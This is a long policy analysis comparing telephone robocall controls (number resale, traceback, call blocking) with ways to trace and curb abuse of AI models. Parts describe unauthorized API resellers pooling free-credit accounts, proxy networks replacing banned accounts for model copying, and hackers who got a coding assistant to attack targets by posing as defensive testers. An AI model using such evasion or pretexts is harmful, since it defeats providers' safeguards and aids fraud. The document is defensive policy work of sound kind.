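Resellers also supply fraudsters with phone numbers. An administrator working for the FCC assigns blocks of numbers to carriers. Those carriers may pass numbers to resellers, which may pass them to other resellers. In a March proposal, the FCC (2026) said that most of its robocall investigations involved resold numbers, usually ones that had passed through several resellers. One car-warranty operation got more than a million numbers from resellers. Staff at Maine's utilities commission have found that even some wholesalers cannot say what happens to all the numbers they hand out.

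A large supply of numbers helps a robocaller avoid software that flags numbers with many suspicious calls. State prosecutors described one operation that sent 4.5 billion calls in under two years using 474.8 million numbers, 72% of which appeared only once. That is slightly more numbers than there are phone connections in the country, so the caller presumably spoofed many of them. But a call from a rented number, unlike one from a spoofed number, can properly get an A-level attestation. Some honest businesses also rotate numbers, often because they think software has wrongly labeled their calls as spam.

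The FCC proposed requiring carriers to name their resellers in their twice-yearly reports on number use. If a carrier couldn't find out what its resellers were doing with the numbers, the FCC would treat the report as deficient. Resellers would also have to promise not to knowingly help illegal robocallers.

The most drastic idea is to limit resale to a single level, so that a reseller could supply numbers only to its own retail customers. The FCC has asked for comment on this without formally proposing it. It also asked whether the original carrier and a reseller that breaks the limit should share liability, and whether a register of reseller relationships could achieve the same goals. The limit would make it much easier to find the company that knows the caller. But it would put honest second-level resellers out of that business, and the FCC does not yet know whether they offer anything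 useful that others don't.

Limits on resale also face legal obstacles. In 1976 the FCC decided that carriers generally could not restrict the resale of their services, and the Communications Act bars local phone companies from prohibiting it. The FCC is asking whether the TRACED Act, which lets it reduce robocallers' access to numbers, is enough to justify an exception.

The rules that the FCC adopted on 19 November 2026 cover companies that get phone numbers directly from the administrator. Telecompaper reports that the new national-security certifications apply to internet-phone companies that already have this access as well as to new applicants. According to *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access*, a legal summary, companies authorized before 8 August 2024 were exempt from the certifications about robocalls, public safety and national security that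 later applicants had to make, until an order of December 2025 extended the duty to everyone.

At that time the FCC (2025) also asked for advice on how to take numbers back from companies that lose their authorization, and how to restrict companies that are on its national-security list or use risky equipment. The November vote addressed part of this. It bars the three big Chinese carriers from direct access to numbers and restricts providers that use Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to WVOC's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The questions the FCC raised in March remain important because a rule about direct access does not by itself stop a company from getting numbers through a reseller.

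### Who resells access to AI models

AI models also reach many customers through other companies, including cloud marketplaces and API gateways. A gateway gives a customer one connection to many models and forwards each request to the chosen provider. Gateways help honest developers compare models or switch when one is down, but the model provider may see only the gateway's account.

Other sellers have no permission. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, investigated several of them in July 2026. One, called Poison Claude, sold access to Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Its operators said openly that they collected cloud accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers, and spread their customers' requests across them. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency and received a key to Poison Claude's own API, which forwarded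 their requests to Anthropic's models and returned the answers.

The operators had left a status page exposed, and it showed 881 users. A similar service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits meant for start-ups and also had fewer than 1,000 users. Both are small, but Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger, partly because people in China often cannot buy American models directly.

A $100 credit resold at 5% to 15% of the official price brings in only $5 to $15, so the seller loses money if opening an account costs more than that. The $15 fake ID that Joseph Cox bought would use up the whole sum. Even an identity check that can be beaten could therefore make small free credits unprofitable to resell, though it would barely affect a seller who has obtained start-up credits worth tens of thousands of dollars.

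Okta recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly, which its own products provide. This protects well against theft but would do less against Poison Claude. The seller controls the pooled accounts and can presumably renew their credentials when they expire, and customers never see those credentials.

The customers take a risk too, since the seller can read everything they send and may give them a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Okta also points out that a seller can collect the questions and answers and sell them as training data.

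### Organized copying

Companies that want to copy a model have used the same methods on a larger scale. In its February 2026 report on the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Anthropic said the copiers bought access through commercial proxy services. These services spread requests across many accounts, some on cloud platforms, and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, much as complicit phone carriers mix scam calls with lawful ones.

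OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" copying, known as distillation, The Next Web reported.

The American companies are accusing their competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the account data behind the accusations. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters, and it is not in itself illegal. But false accounts and hidden resale break the providers' rules even if distillation is acceptable, and these are the practices that resemble telephone fraud.

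### What a model provider could require of resellers

Anthropic's commercial terms already forbid customers to resell its services without its approval, and OpenAI's business terms forbid them to buy, sell or transfer API keys. Amazon asks first-time users of Anthropic's models on its cloud to describe their company and what they plan to do. The contract terms give a provider clear grounds to close a reseller's account, but they don't help it find the account. Poison Claude was probably breaking several contracts at once, and its operators advertised that it was.

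A provider could also publish a register of the resellers it has authorized, so that customers could tell them from fake ones. A register shared by several providers would be more effective, because a reseller that one company had expelled could not quietly move to the next. No AI company is currently required to refuse a reseller that another provider has dropped. As the telephone register shows, if resellers can write their own entries and nobody checks them, the worst ones will file under somebody else's name.

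Providers could also require a reseller to attach a stable label to each user, instead of only offering a field for one. The label need not contain a name. A dishonest reseller could invent labels or give one copier a thousand of them, but audits would make this riskier. The provider could pick a few labels at random and ask for the customer records behind them, including payments, which are harder to invent than labels. The FCC has asked whether carriers should face independent audits of how they vet each other, and the same reasoning applies to AI resellers. An auditor would need only a small sample of records, so most users' identities could stay with the reseller.

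Limiting the number of resale levels would be legally simpler for AI than for phone numbers, because a model provider can generally put such a limit in its contracts, but it could do more damage. A single-level limit would ban a small firm from building an app on a gateway that buys from a cloud marketplace, even though all three businesses may be honest and useful. A better rule would allow extra levels if each company passes on the user's label unchanged and can identify its direct customer when asked.

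None of this would bind resellers who never asked for permission. A model provider facing one sees only what look like thousands of separate customers, so it has to work out from account activity that one reseller controls them. For example, many new accounts may share payment details or take turns sending one customer's requests. Phone carriers at least receive calls from a company with a name and a register entry, though both are sometimes false.

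## Can abuse be traced back to the account it came from?

Investigators can often trace a scam call to the carrier that put it on the network, because each carrier on the route knows which company handed it the call. But a phishing email written by an AI model doesn't show which model or account produced it. AI companies therefore mostly start with a suspicious account and look for the people harmed through it.

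### How a traceback works

The pensioner in Ohio can report the call from her supposed bank, but she can't order a traceback. The Industry Traceback Group generally takes cases from large carriers on its steering committee, companies that screen calls for spam, law enforcement, and organizations that callers impersonate. Her bank could therefore ask for a trace, possibly for a fee. So could a screening company such as YouMail. Its customers flag suspicious voicemails, and YouMail passes the recordings and call details to the group, according to the FCC.

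Before starting, the group's staff apply three tests. The Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022) require a credible source, calls that staff consider fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and a case that justifies using the group's "scarce resources". The trace then goes like this:

1. Staff enter the details of the call in a secure online portal, which notifies the terminating provider.
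2. That provider finds the call in its records and names the company that handed it over.
3. The portal puts the same question to that company, and so on up the route. Each company has 24 hours to answer.
4. The trace ends at the originating provider, which identifies the customer and reports what it did about him, or at a dead end. The portal marks dead ends "No Response" or "Not Found".
5. The group may refer the case to the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

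Carriers can contest a trace. The Industry Traceback Group's *ITG Update*, an email to carriers, explains how they can submit evidence that conflicts with the group's own.

The group doesn't record calls or monitor networks. Enforcement agencies can see trace results in the portal, but they need a subpoena or similar order to get a particular customer's records from the group, except in emergencies.

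Early on, investigators needed a separate subpoena for every carrier on a call's route. The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), which promotes the traceback system to governments in Southeast Asia, cites a case the FCC described to Congress. It would have taken at least four subpoenas and two to three months, but the group traced it in less than a day. In June 2025, the group's director told Congress about a more urgent case (Bercu, *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*). Someone had phoned an anonymous threat to a rural high school in West Virginia, and the police didn't know which carrier to ask. The group found the originating provider within hours, which helped the police establish that the call wasn't local and clear the school safely.

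Congress required the FCC to register a single body for this work. A single body makes sense because the process crosses many companies, and a carrier can answer within a day only if it knows where genuine requests come from. The body must be neutral and competent, publish its working practices and focus on abusive traffic, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026). The FCC invites rivals to apply every year, but none did in 2024. None applied in 2025 either, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025).

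The group may not be entirely neutral. Its executive committee consists of carriers that fund it at specified levels, and it has sole discretion to label a carrier non-cooperative. It also automatically suspends any member that a government agency formally accuses of being responsible for illegal robocalls, before anyone has ruled on the accusation. This is presumably why Telnyx was suspended for about a year.

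### What the figures show

The Industry Traceback Group gave the FCC these figures in May 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks that ended with the caller warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
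| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 |

The drop from 84% to 69% may reflect an unusual 2023 rather than more lenient carriers. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), Rupy, a telecom lawyer who helped to develop the group, writes that the share was nearly 70% in the group's review of 2022. The growing number of live calls may also have contributed, since a carrier can more easily recognize a customer who plays one recording to 100,000 people than one who talks to a few dozen.

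Both percentages exclude traces that failed, and they count a warning the same as a disconnection, even though a caller who gets a warning can keep calling. So neither one measures the share of scammers who were stopped.

The FCC asked for the 2025 figures by 1 May 2026 (*Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts*, 2026) for its yearly report to Congress, which last came out on 23 December 2025. Until the next report, the serial numbers on traceback requests give a rough idea of the pace. An August 2026 order (FCC, 2026) lists numbers around 21,400 in early December 2024 and 29,400 in mid-July 2025. That is an increase of about 8,000 in seven months, compared with 5,014 US tracebacks in all of 2024. Although some numbers may belong to requests that produced no traceback, the increase suggests that the group that runs the tracebacks at least doubled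 its pace. The group's workshop page puts the total so far at about 40,000, which is consistent with a faster pace.

Even so, the group traces only about one in every ten million robocalls, since it runs 5,000 traces a year and there are about 4.2 billion robocalls a month. A single trace can represent a campaign of a million nearly identical calls, so the group learns more than this ratio implies. But it chooses what to trace, and USTelecom warns that it can't run every trace requested. In 2024 it traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes because it had started a project on them, and it cautions that this number is weak evidence of how common they are. The jump in traces of live scams also partly reflects what the group chose to trace.

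### Carriers that don't answer

If one carrier doesn't answer a trace request, everyone upstream of it can remain unidentified. The group alerts the next carrier downstream, both before and after the request expires, because that carrier does business with the unresponsive one and can threaten to stop. Since October 2022, every carrier that uses the portal has been able to see which companies repeatedly fail to answer. In a letter filed with the FCC, the group reported that after that, failed traces became less common relative to traces that reached the caller.

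Some carriers answer the group's requests by saying they can't find the call, and the group saw more of this in 2024. This excuse is hard to disprove, and sometimes it is true, because an impostor may have used the carrier's name. The group now puts the responsibility on the downstream carrier that named the impostor or the uncooperative company. This seems fair, since that carrier accepted the calls and should know who paid for them.

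The FCC can also cut off a carrier that ignores traceback requests. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database, and other carriers had two days to stop accepting their calls (Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026)). That brought the total removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400, according to Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026).

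Each of the eight had promised in its register entry to answer traceback requests, and each had then ignored between three and twelve of them. The FCC didn't have to prove that any of them had knowingly helped a fraudster, which would have been much harder, so stalling is a poor strategy, at least in principle.

In practice the eight companies had plenty of time. Advantage Investors ignored twelve requests in February and March 2024. The FCC emailed it a warning on 29 September 2025, gave it a last chance in August 2026 and removed it in November, more than two and a half years after the first missed request. The August order had named nine companies, but one, Collection 3 LLC, presumably answered in time. This procedure would not have deterred a company that planned to send scam calls for six months and then disappear.

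Three of the eight, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, have consecutive file numbers in the register and filed their entries on the same day in April 2024. It looks as though one person filed all three, though this may be a coincidence. The FCC's order treats them as separate companies.

The FCC moved faster against SK Teleco, the carrier whose scam calls others kept accepting. It notified SK Teleco on 2 December 2025 and found in April that the company had broken the 24-hour rule, according to the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026). On 12 June the FCC (2026) ordered other carriers to block SK Teleco's calls, some of which had impersonated Walmart. The traceback group says SK Teleco ignored 16 requests and calls this the first shutdown to result from the 24-hour rule. It still took six months from notice to order, and carriers directly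 downstream had up to 30 more days to start blocking.

### From a phishing email to a model

Suppose the pensioner instead gets a phishing email that an AI model wrote for the fraudster. To find the fraudster's account with the AI company, an investigator has to work out which model wrote the text, which company ran the model, and which customer asked for the text.

The email's routing data lead to the email account that sent it, but not to the AI account used to write it. The text normally carries no identifier. Software that claims to recognize AI writing is unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to some of its models' text by slightly shifting the choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern. The pattern can show that a Google model probably wrote a passage, but not which user requested it. Detecting the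 pattern also takes a fair amount of text and gets harder when somebody rewrites or translates the passage, so a three-line email about a frozen bank account is close to the hardest kind of text to check.

Audio is easier to trace. After robocalls imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024, the security firm Pindrop analyzed the recording and concluded that it very likely came from ElevenLabs' software. Within days, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made it. This trace worked because the recording was public, the case was famous and only a few companies sold such realistic synthetic voices.

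Even when the investigator knows the model, a cloud marketplace or gateway may hold the only record of the user, and with an open-weight model there may be no company to ask. If the investigator finds the right company, that company can search its records for sentences from the email. This is the most promising step, but the search may miss a draft that the fraudster edited, and stock phrases match too many other answers. As an invented example, suppose a provider has a billion answers on file and one in ten million contains the same sentence by chance. The search would return about a hundred innocent customers and at most one fraudster. Searches therefore need a long or unusual passage.

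Criminals also use more than one model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Tracing a finished video would have led to the company whose generator made it, but OpenAI had the evidence of what the group was planning.

Malware is usually no easier to attribute than text, but some malicious programs query a model while they run, and they need an API key to do so. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The program had an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face write commands for the infected computer. A key inside such a program identifies a provider and an account, which makes it AI's closest equivalent to the signature on a phone call. If the key was stolen, however, it leads investigators first to another victim.

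### How long the evidence lasts

Tracing abuse to an account depends on records that providers delete. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. US phone carriers must keep billing records for long-distance calls for 18 months.

According to the FCC's August order, the traceback group's requests reached the nine silent carriers between one and twenty days after the calls. An AI company that keeps its records for 30 days could have answered requests that arrived this quickly, while one that keeps them for a week would often have been too late. But victims may take months to notice or report a fraud, and the fraudster may have written the letter long before sending it.

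Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the answers after the model replies. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider can still scan the text as it passes through, but it can't search later for a phishing email it missed at the time. If an app with a million users had such a contract, the provider would have little except billing data, and only the app's operator could identify who wrote what.

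Providers can keep suspicious material longer than other material. Anthropic, for example, has said that when it flags requests and answers for breaking its rules, it may keep them for up to two years. This preserves evidence of attempts to build a weapon much better than evidence of fraud, because a scammer may ask only for a polite letter about a frozen bank account, which is seldom flagged.

Keeping everything would help investigators but expose many innocent people's private conversations. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. The order didn't cover customers with zero-retention contracts.

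As a compromise, a provider could delete the text but keep fingerprints of it, which are short codes calculated from overlapping strings of words. It could then check a suspect email against the fingerprints and still find a match after small edits. This poses some privacy risk, since anyone with access to the fingerprints could test whether a particular customer had written a particular passage, but it would be far less intrusive than storing the conversations.

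### What AI companies report and share

In the best-known case of an AI company tracing abuse to its source, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. It investigated for about ten days, starting with the accounts. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company banned the accounts, warned the organizations it could identify and informed the authorities.

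This method suits an AI company better than a phone company, because an AI company can see a customer's instructions and sometimes the names of his targets. But it finds only abuse that looks suspicious from inside the account. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic's report lacked technical details, such as internet addresses and samples of the malicious code, that would have let other companies check its claims or search their own systems.

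OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024 and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Like tracebacks, the reports cover selected cases, and outsiders can't tell how many the company missed or left out. The reports also don't have to follow a common format, so people can't add up the cases across companies as they can with the traceback group's yearly figures.

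Tracing abuse to an account sometimes requires two companies to work together. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. Microsoft already tracked the groups through its security business and OpenAI had the accounts, so neither could have matched the groups to their accounts as easily alone.

Wider sharing among companies is more recent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. They have a stronger financial reason to stop copying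 than any other misuse.

Official channels also exist, but they mostly serve purposes other than tracing abuse to an account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide in January 2025 on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about attacks. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets deadlines from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm. The theft of one pensioner's savings would be unlikely to count as a serious incident, and the reporting duty doesn't require companies to find the customer responsible.

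The closest parallel to the traceback group is the system for reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report apparent cases to one private body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and to preserve the evidence for a year. OpenAI sent it about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Tracing fraud would also need a legal duty to report, a single recipient and preserved evidence. But child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever holds it, while a scam letter becomes a crime only because of how somebody uses it.

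### Would a shared traceback body for AI work?

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where companies would share information about AI-related security threats. Such a center could spread warnings, but it wouldn't trace a given message to an account.

A body that did so would have to work differently from the telephone version. The traceback group can start with the victim's carrier and ask one company at a time. An AI body usually wouldn't know where to start, so it would have to send the suspect text to every participating provider and ask each whether its model had written the text. Once a provider found a match, the body could follow the resale chain one company at a time, from the model provider to the cloud marketplace, the app and finally the user. The telephone method would carry over best to this stage, because each company in the chain knows its direct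 customer.

The workshop page lists what a country needs to begin telephone traceback: a designated body, a legal basis for sharing data, a supply of suspect cases, and a penalty for not cooperating that doesn't depend on proving fraud. Prosecution can come later. AI companies have pieces of the first three, but nothing like the FCC's power to cut off a carrier that doesn't respond. An app developer that refused to say which user wrote a phishing email would face only the penalties its AI supplier chose to impose. Suppliers could close this gap by requiring developers to answer traceback requests quickly as a condition of API access, and suspending accounts that repeatedly fail to respond.

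Cases would have to come from outside, and banks are the obvious source. The traceback group is already running a trial with several large banks and carriers. When a bank reports that someone is spoofing its number, the resulting trace helps find other likely victims.

Privacy is the most serious objection. In a telephone traceback, carriers report who handed them a call, while tracing AI misuse would mean searching what people wrote, including medical questions, legal problems and drafts they never sent. A government could also use such searches to find the author of an anonymous leaflet. Copying the telephone rules would partly answer this objection. Each provider would search its own records and report only a match and the next company in the chain, and the police would need a court order to learn the customer's name. The traceback group's criteria for opening a trace would need to be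 narrower, because its staff may pursue calls they consider merely "abusive", which is far too broad a term for written text. A body limited to fraud, malware and a few other defined crimes would be easier to defend.

These rules don't deal with the pressure on providers to keep more data. Once a body can ask providers where abuse came from, a provider that has deleted its records looks uncooperative, much like a carrier that can't find its record of a call. The rules would therefore have to allow a provider to answer that it no longer has the records, if it followed its published retention period.

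Sharing information about customers also raises a competition law problem, because rival companies could agree to shut out a reseller that undercuts them, or learn about each other's business. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what AI companies shared about copying. The risk is manageable. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption. But that act was written for hacking rather than scam letters, and Congress let it lapse in the fall of 2025 before renewing it temporarily. An AI body could reduce the risk by passing on evidence about particular incidents and letting each company decide what to do about its own customer.

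The traceback group wants legal protection too. Bercu asked Congress to shield it from nuisance lawsuits, and Rupy supports a bill that would grant immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information. A similar body for AI misuse would probably ask for the same. Immunity would encourage companies to take part, but a business that the body wrongly named would have little recourse. The business should at least be able to see and answer the evidence before anyone publishes its name.

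If such a body started small, it would do best with API keys found in malware, cloned voices and abuse that passes through resellers, because those cases offer something to trace. Short scam texts should come last. For the pensioner's email, the phone number it tells her to call is a better lead than the wording. The traceback group already follows such numbers to the customers who rent them, a procedure it calls "trace forward", which works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

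## How do providers detect and block abuse without cutting off honest customers?

Phone carriers automatically block calls that are almost certainly fake, such as those from numbers nobody could be using, and judge the rest by how likely they are to be fake. AI companies have better evidence, because they can read what their customers write. But honest customers who lose their AI accounts have fewer ways to find out why and get the decision reversed than businesses whose calls are wrongly blocked.

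### Numbers that can never make a call

The safest calls to block are those that show a number no genuine call could come from. Carriers keep such numbers on a do-not-originate list, which may include the invalid, unused and incoming-only numbers that the FCC first allowed them to block. If the pensioner's bank never makes calls from the fraud line printed on its cards, it can ask carriers to list that number, and a call that spoofs it should never reach her.

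Somos, a company that manages phone numbering data, told the FCC that about 70% of ten-digit combinations belong to no carrier and should never appear on a call. Somos wanted the FCC to make carriers block all of them. The FCC refused in its February 2025 order, partly because older equipment can store only a limited list and partly because an unused number may go to a new customer at any time. Each carrier can therefore choose which numbers to block, as long as it includes the obvious ones. If one carrier lets a call through, the next may still block it.

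In 2022, the FCC required gateway providers to use these lists. Since September 2024, mobile carriers have also had to block texts from listed numbers, according to the FCC. The February 2025 order extended the duty to every carrier on a call's route, but when the FCC published the rule that March, it postponed the extension indefinitely until the White House budget office approved the paperwork.

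The FCC knew of no carrier that had faced liability for this kind of blocking since 2017, so it saw no need to protect carriers from lawsuits over it. The lack of known liability is some evidence that mistakes are rare.

### Calls from abroad with domestic numbers

A call from abroad that shows a domestic landline number is nearly as suspicious, although a foreign call center may have permission to show a British client's number. When BT began blocking such calls as they entered its network, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month. BT told Ofcom that it received very few complaints about calls blocked in error.

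Mobile numbers are much harder to judge. In early 2026 Ofcom asked mobile operators how many calls arrived from abroad showing British mobile numbers and how many calls their own customers had made while traveling. The arriving calls outnumbered the calls known to be genuine by about six to one, with estimates for individual operators ranging from four to one to thirteen to one. Not all of the remaining calls were fraudulent, because some companies sell virtual mobile numbers whose calls start in a foreign data center.

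When a traveler calls home to Britain over a 4G or 5G network, the call normally passes through her own British carrier, which checks the number. Calls over older networks may skip that check, so if carriers blocked every unverified call, some travelers could not phone home. Ofcom therefore decided that carriers should hide the number on unverified calls instead of blocking them. The consumer group Which? disagreed, pointing out that Ofcom had never estimated what blocking would cost.

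Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia have a more precise solution, which checks with the number's home network in real time whether the customer is abroad. Ofcom thought this would be slow and expensive in Britain, where customers often keep their numbers when they change carriers. One version would also need a live database of every British customer who is abroad, which burglars could use to find empty homes.

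### Traffic patterns, complaints and decoy lines

Many scam calls show numbers that could be genuine. To find these calls, carriers use software that measures each number's calling patterns. Fraud is more likely if a number makes thousands of calls within minutes, if its calls last only a few seconds on average, if few are answered, or if it dials numbers in sequence. None of these signs proves fraud, because a school district announcing a snow day also makes thousands of very short calls early in the morning, many of which go to voicemail.

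Complaints can show what the caller said, which traffic data cannot. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* describes a loan offer that went out in well over 30 million calls that month. People reported getting it repeatedly, though they had never applied for a loan. YouMail says such reports let its own app and various carriers block a number immediately. But a complaint comes only after somebody has received the call, and most people never complain. If the caller spoofed the number, the complaints also count against its innocent owner.

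Decoy lines are unused phone numbers set up to receive unwanted calls. Researchers at North Carolina State University ran 66,606 of them for 11 months and received about 1.5 million calls. An honest caller may reach a decoy by misdialing or by looking for the number's previous owner, but won't play the same recording to a hundred of them in an hour. Decoys therefore catch mass robocalls but rarely catch scammers who dial by hand.

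The FCC requires carriers to block calls based on the most certain evidence, but only allows them to block based on traffic patterns. In February 2025 it again declined to require pattern-based blocking. Carriers can also label a call "Scam likely" instead of blocking it, which lets the recipient decide whether to answer.

### Protection for carriers and for blocked callers

The FCC (2020) adopted safe harbors that protect carriers that block wanted calls by mistake. In 2021 it extended them to network-wide blocking of calls that are highly likely to be illegal, which carriers can do without their customers' consent.

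To qualify for this protection, a carrier must offer a single point of contact where callers can report mistakes free of charge, and must resolve those reports within a reasonable time, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Carriers must also make all reasonable efforts to let through calls from emergency centers and government alert numbers. They may block a call to 911 only if they know "without a doubt" that it is unlawful. Wrongly blocking an emergency call could lead to someone's death, a far more serious harm than a lost sale.

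Callers also need to know when a carrier has blocked them. Since 25 March 2026, a carrier whose software blocks a call on an internet-protocol network has had to immediately return the code 603+. Carriers could previously use plain 603, which phone systems also send when somebody declines a call, so a business could not easily tell whether its call had been blocked or declined. The carrier must give an update on any dispute within 24 hours. Its own customers can ask for a list of the calls to them that it blocked.

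The industry has also set its own deadlines. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026) commits participating carriers and their software suppliers to settle 95% of valid disputes within two business days, or one day for urgent calls such as fraud alerts, login codes and medical notices. They should not charge a fee, require an account or use the dispute to sell anything. The commitment covers mislabeled calls as well as blocked ones, but it is voluntary and does not require carriers to publish how often they were wrong.

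### What counts of blocked calls can show

Australian carriers blocked 109.3 million scam calls and 45.2 million scam texts from January to March 2026, according to the country's communications regulator, ACMA (2026). ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026) reports 109.9 million blocked calls and 41.1 million blocked texts for the previous quarter. Carriers have blocked more than four billion calls and texts since the country's anti-scam rules began in December 2020.

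These numbers are impressive, but they don't show what share of scam calls carriers catch. In a 2023 television interview published by the Australian Department of Infrastructure, the presenter said carriers had blocked more than 250 million scam calls in three months and asked the communications minister how many still got through. She replied that the figure gave a sense of the scale of the problem, but she did not answer the question. The quarterly count of blocked calls has since fallen by more than half, which could mean that scammers make fewer calls to Australia or that carriers catch a smaller share of them.

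Complaints help to separate the two explanations. ACMA received 2,772 complaints about scam calls in the year to June 2024 and 1,281 the following year. It received 790 in the nine months to March 2026, or about 1,050 a year. Complaints about scam texts fell from 334 to 87 and then to 64 over the same periods. Commsrisk, which is usually critical of regulators, puts the fall in scam-call complaints at 91% over four years. If the filters were missing more calls, we would expect complaints to rise. Australians are therefore probably getting fewer scam calls, although some people may have stopped complaining.

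British figures for texts are harder to interpret. Mobile UK, which represents the mobile operators, reports that its members blocked 97.1 million scam texts in January 2026, 49.1 million in February and 20.7 million in March. It presents the figures as a sign that the filters work, but the count would also have dropped if scammers had moved to messaging apps or the filters had begun to miss more texts.

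### Why an accurate detector flags mostly honest people

Suppose a model provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to abusers. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It therefore flags 95 abusers and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts are innocent.

If *A* is the number of abusers, *H* the number of honest customers, *c* the share of abusers caught and *f* the share of honest customers flagged, then the share of flagged accounts that are really abusive is

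*cA* / (*cA* + *fH*)

Honest customers are so numerous that *f* matters far more than *c*.

| Honest customers wrongly flagged | Abusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Abusers among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per account, the first detector creates about 1,680 hours of work, or 42 weeks for one person, while the last creates 33 hours. But about half of the last detector's flags are still wrong, which is too many for a provider to close accounts without a further check.

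Combining tests helps providers avoid blocking honest customers. If two tests each flag 1% of honest customers, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of honest customers fail both. About 90% of abusers would still fail both. In practice, though, the mistakes are often related. A security researcher may ask about malicious software and send unusual volumes of requests at odd hours, failing both tests for the same innocent reason.

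The number of requests each customer sends also affects how many honest customers get flagged. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and the average customer sends 1,000 requests. About 9.5% of honest customers would get at least one flag. If a provider with a million customers closed accounts after a single flag, it would lose roughly 95,000 of them. A provider can refuse one answer on fairly weak evidence because the penalty is small, but it needs much stronger evidence to close an account that a company's product depends on.

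### What each company has to go on

The more a company can see, the more its checks intrude on honest customers. Call records alone can reveal private details, such as how often someone phones a clinic. A model provider handles medical questions, draft resignation letters and much else that customers would not want a stranger to read.

Either a bank or a thief might ask for a polite letter about a frozen bank account, so the provider has to look at what else the customer asks for. If the same customer also wants a script for persuading people to read out their passwords, the letter looks much more suspicious. But watching an account over time is more intrusive than checking one request.

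Compute providers have to rely mainly on billing and usage records, along with any complaints about attacks launched from their machines. A sudden tenfold rise in use might mean a stolen account or a start-up whose product has become popular. The provider could learn more by inspecting the customer's data, but keeping that data private is much of what it sells.

The decisive evidence of abuse may lie outside the provider's own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers seldom stick to one platform, so any one provider may see only a harmless-looking part of their activity.

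### How AI companies look for abuse

The main tool is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories such as "fraud" or "harmless". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as versions of its model Claude with special instructions or extra training. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. If one detects misuse, the company can act against the whole account.

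OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and user reports as ways to detect abuse. Employees may review what these flag, and the company can then warn the customer, limit the account or close it.

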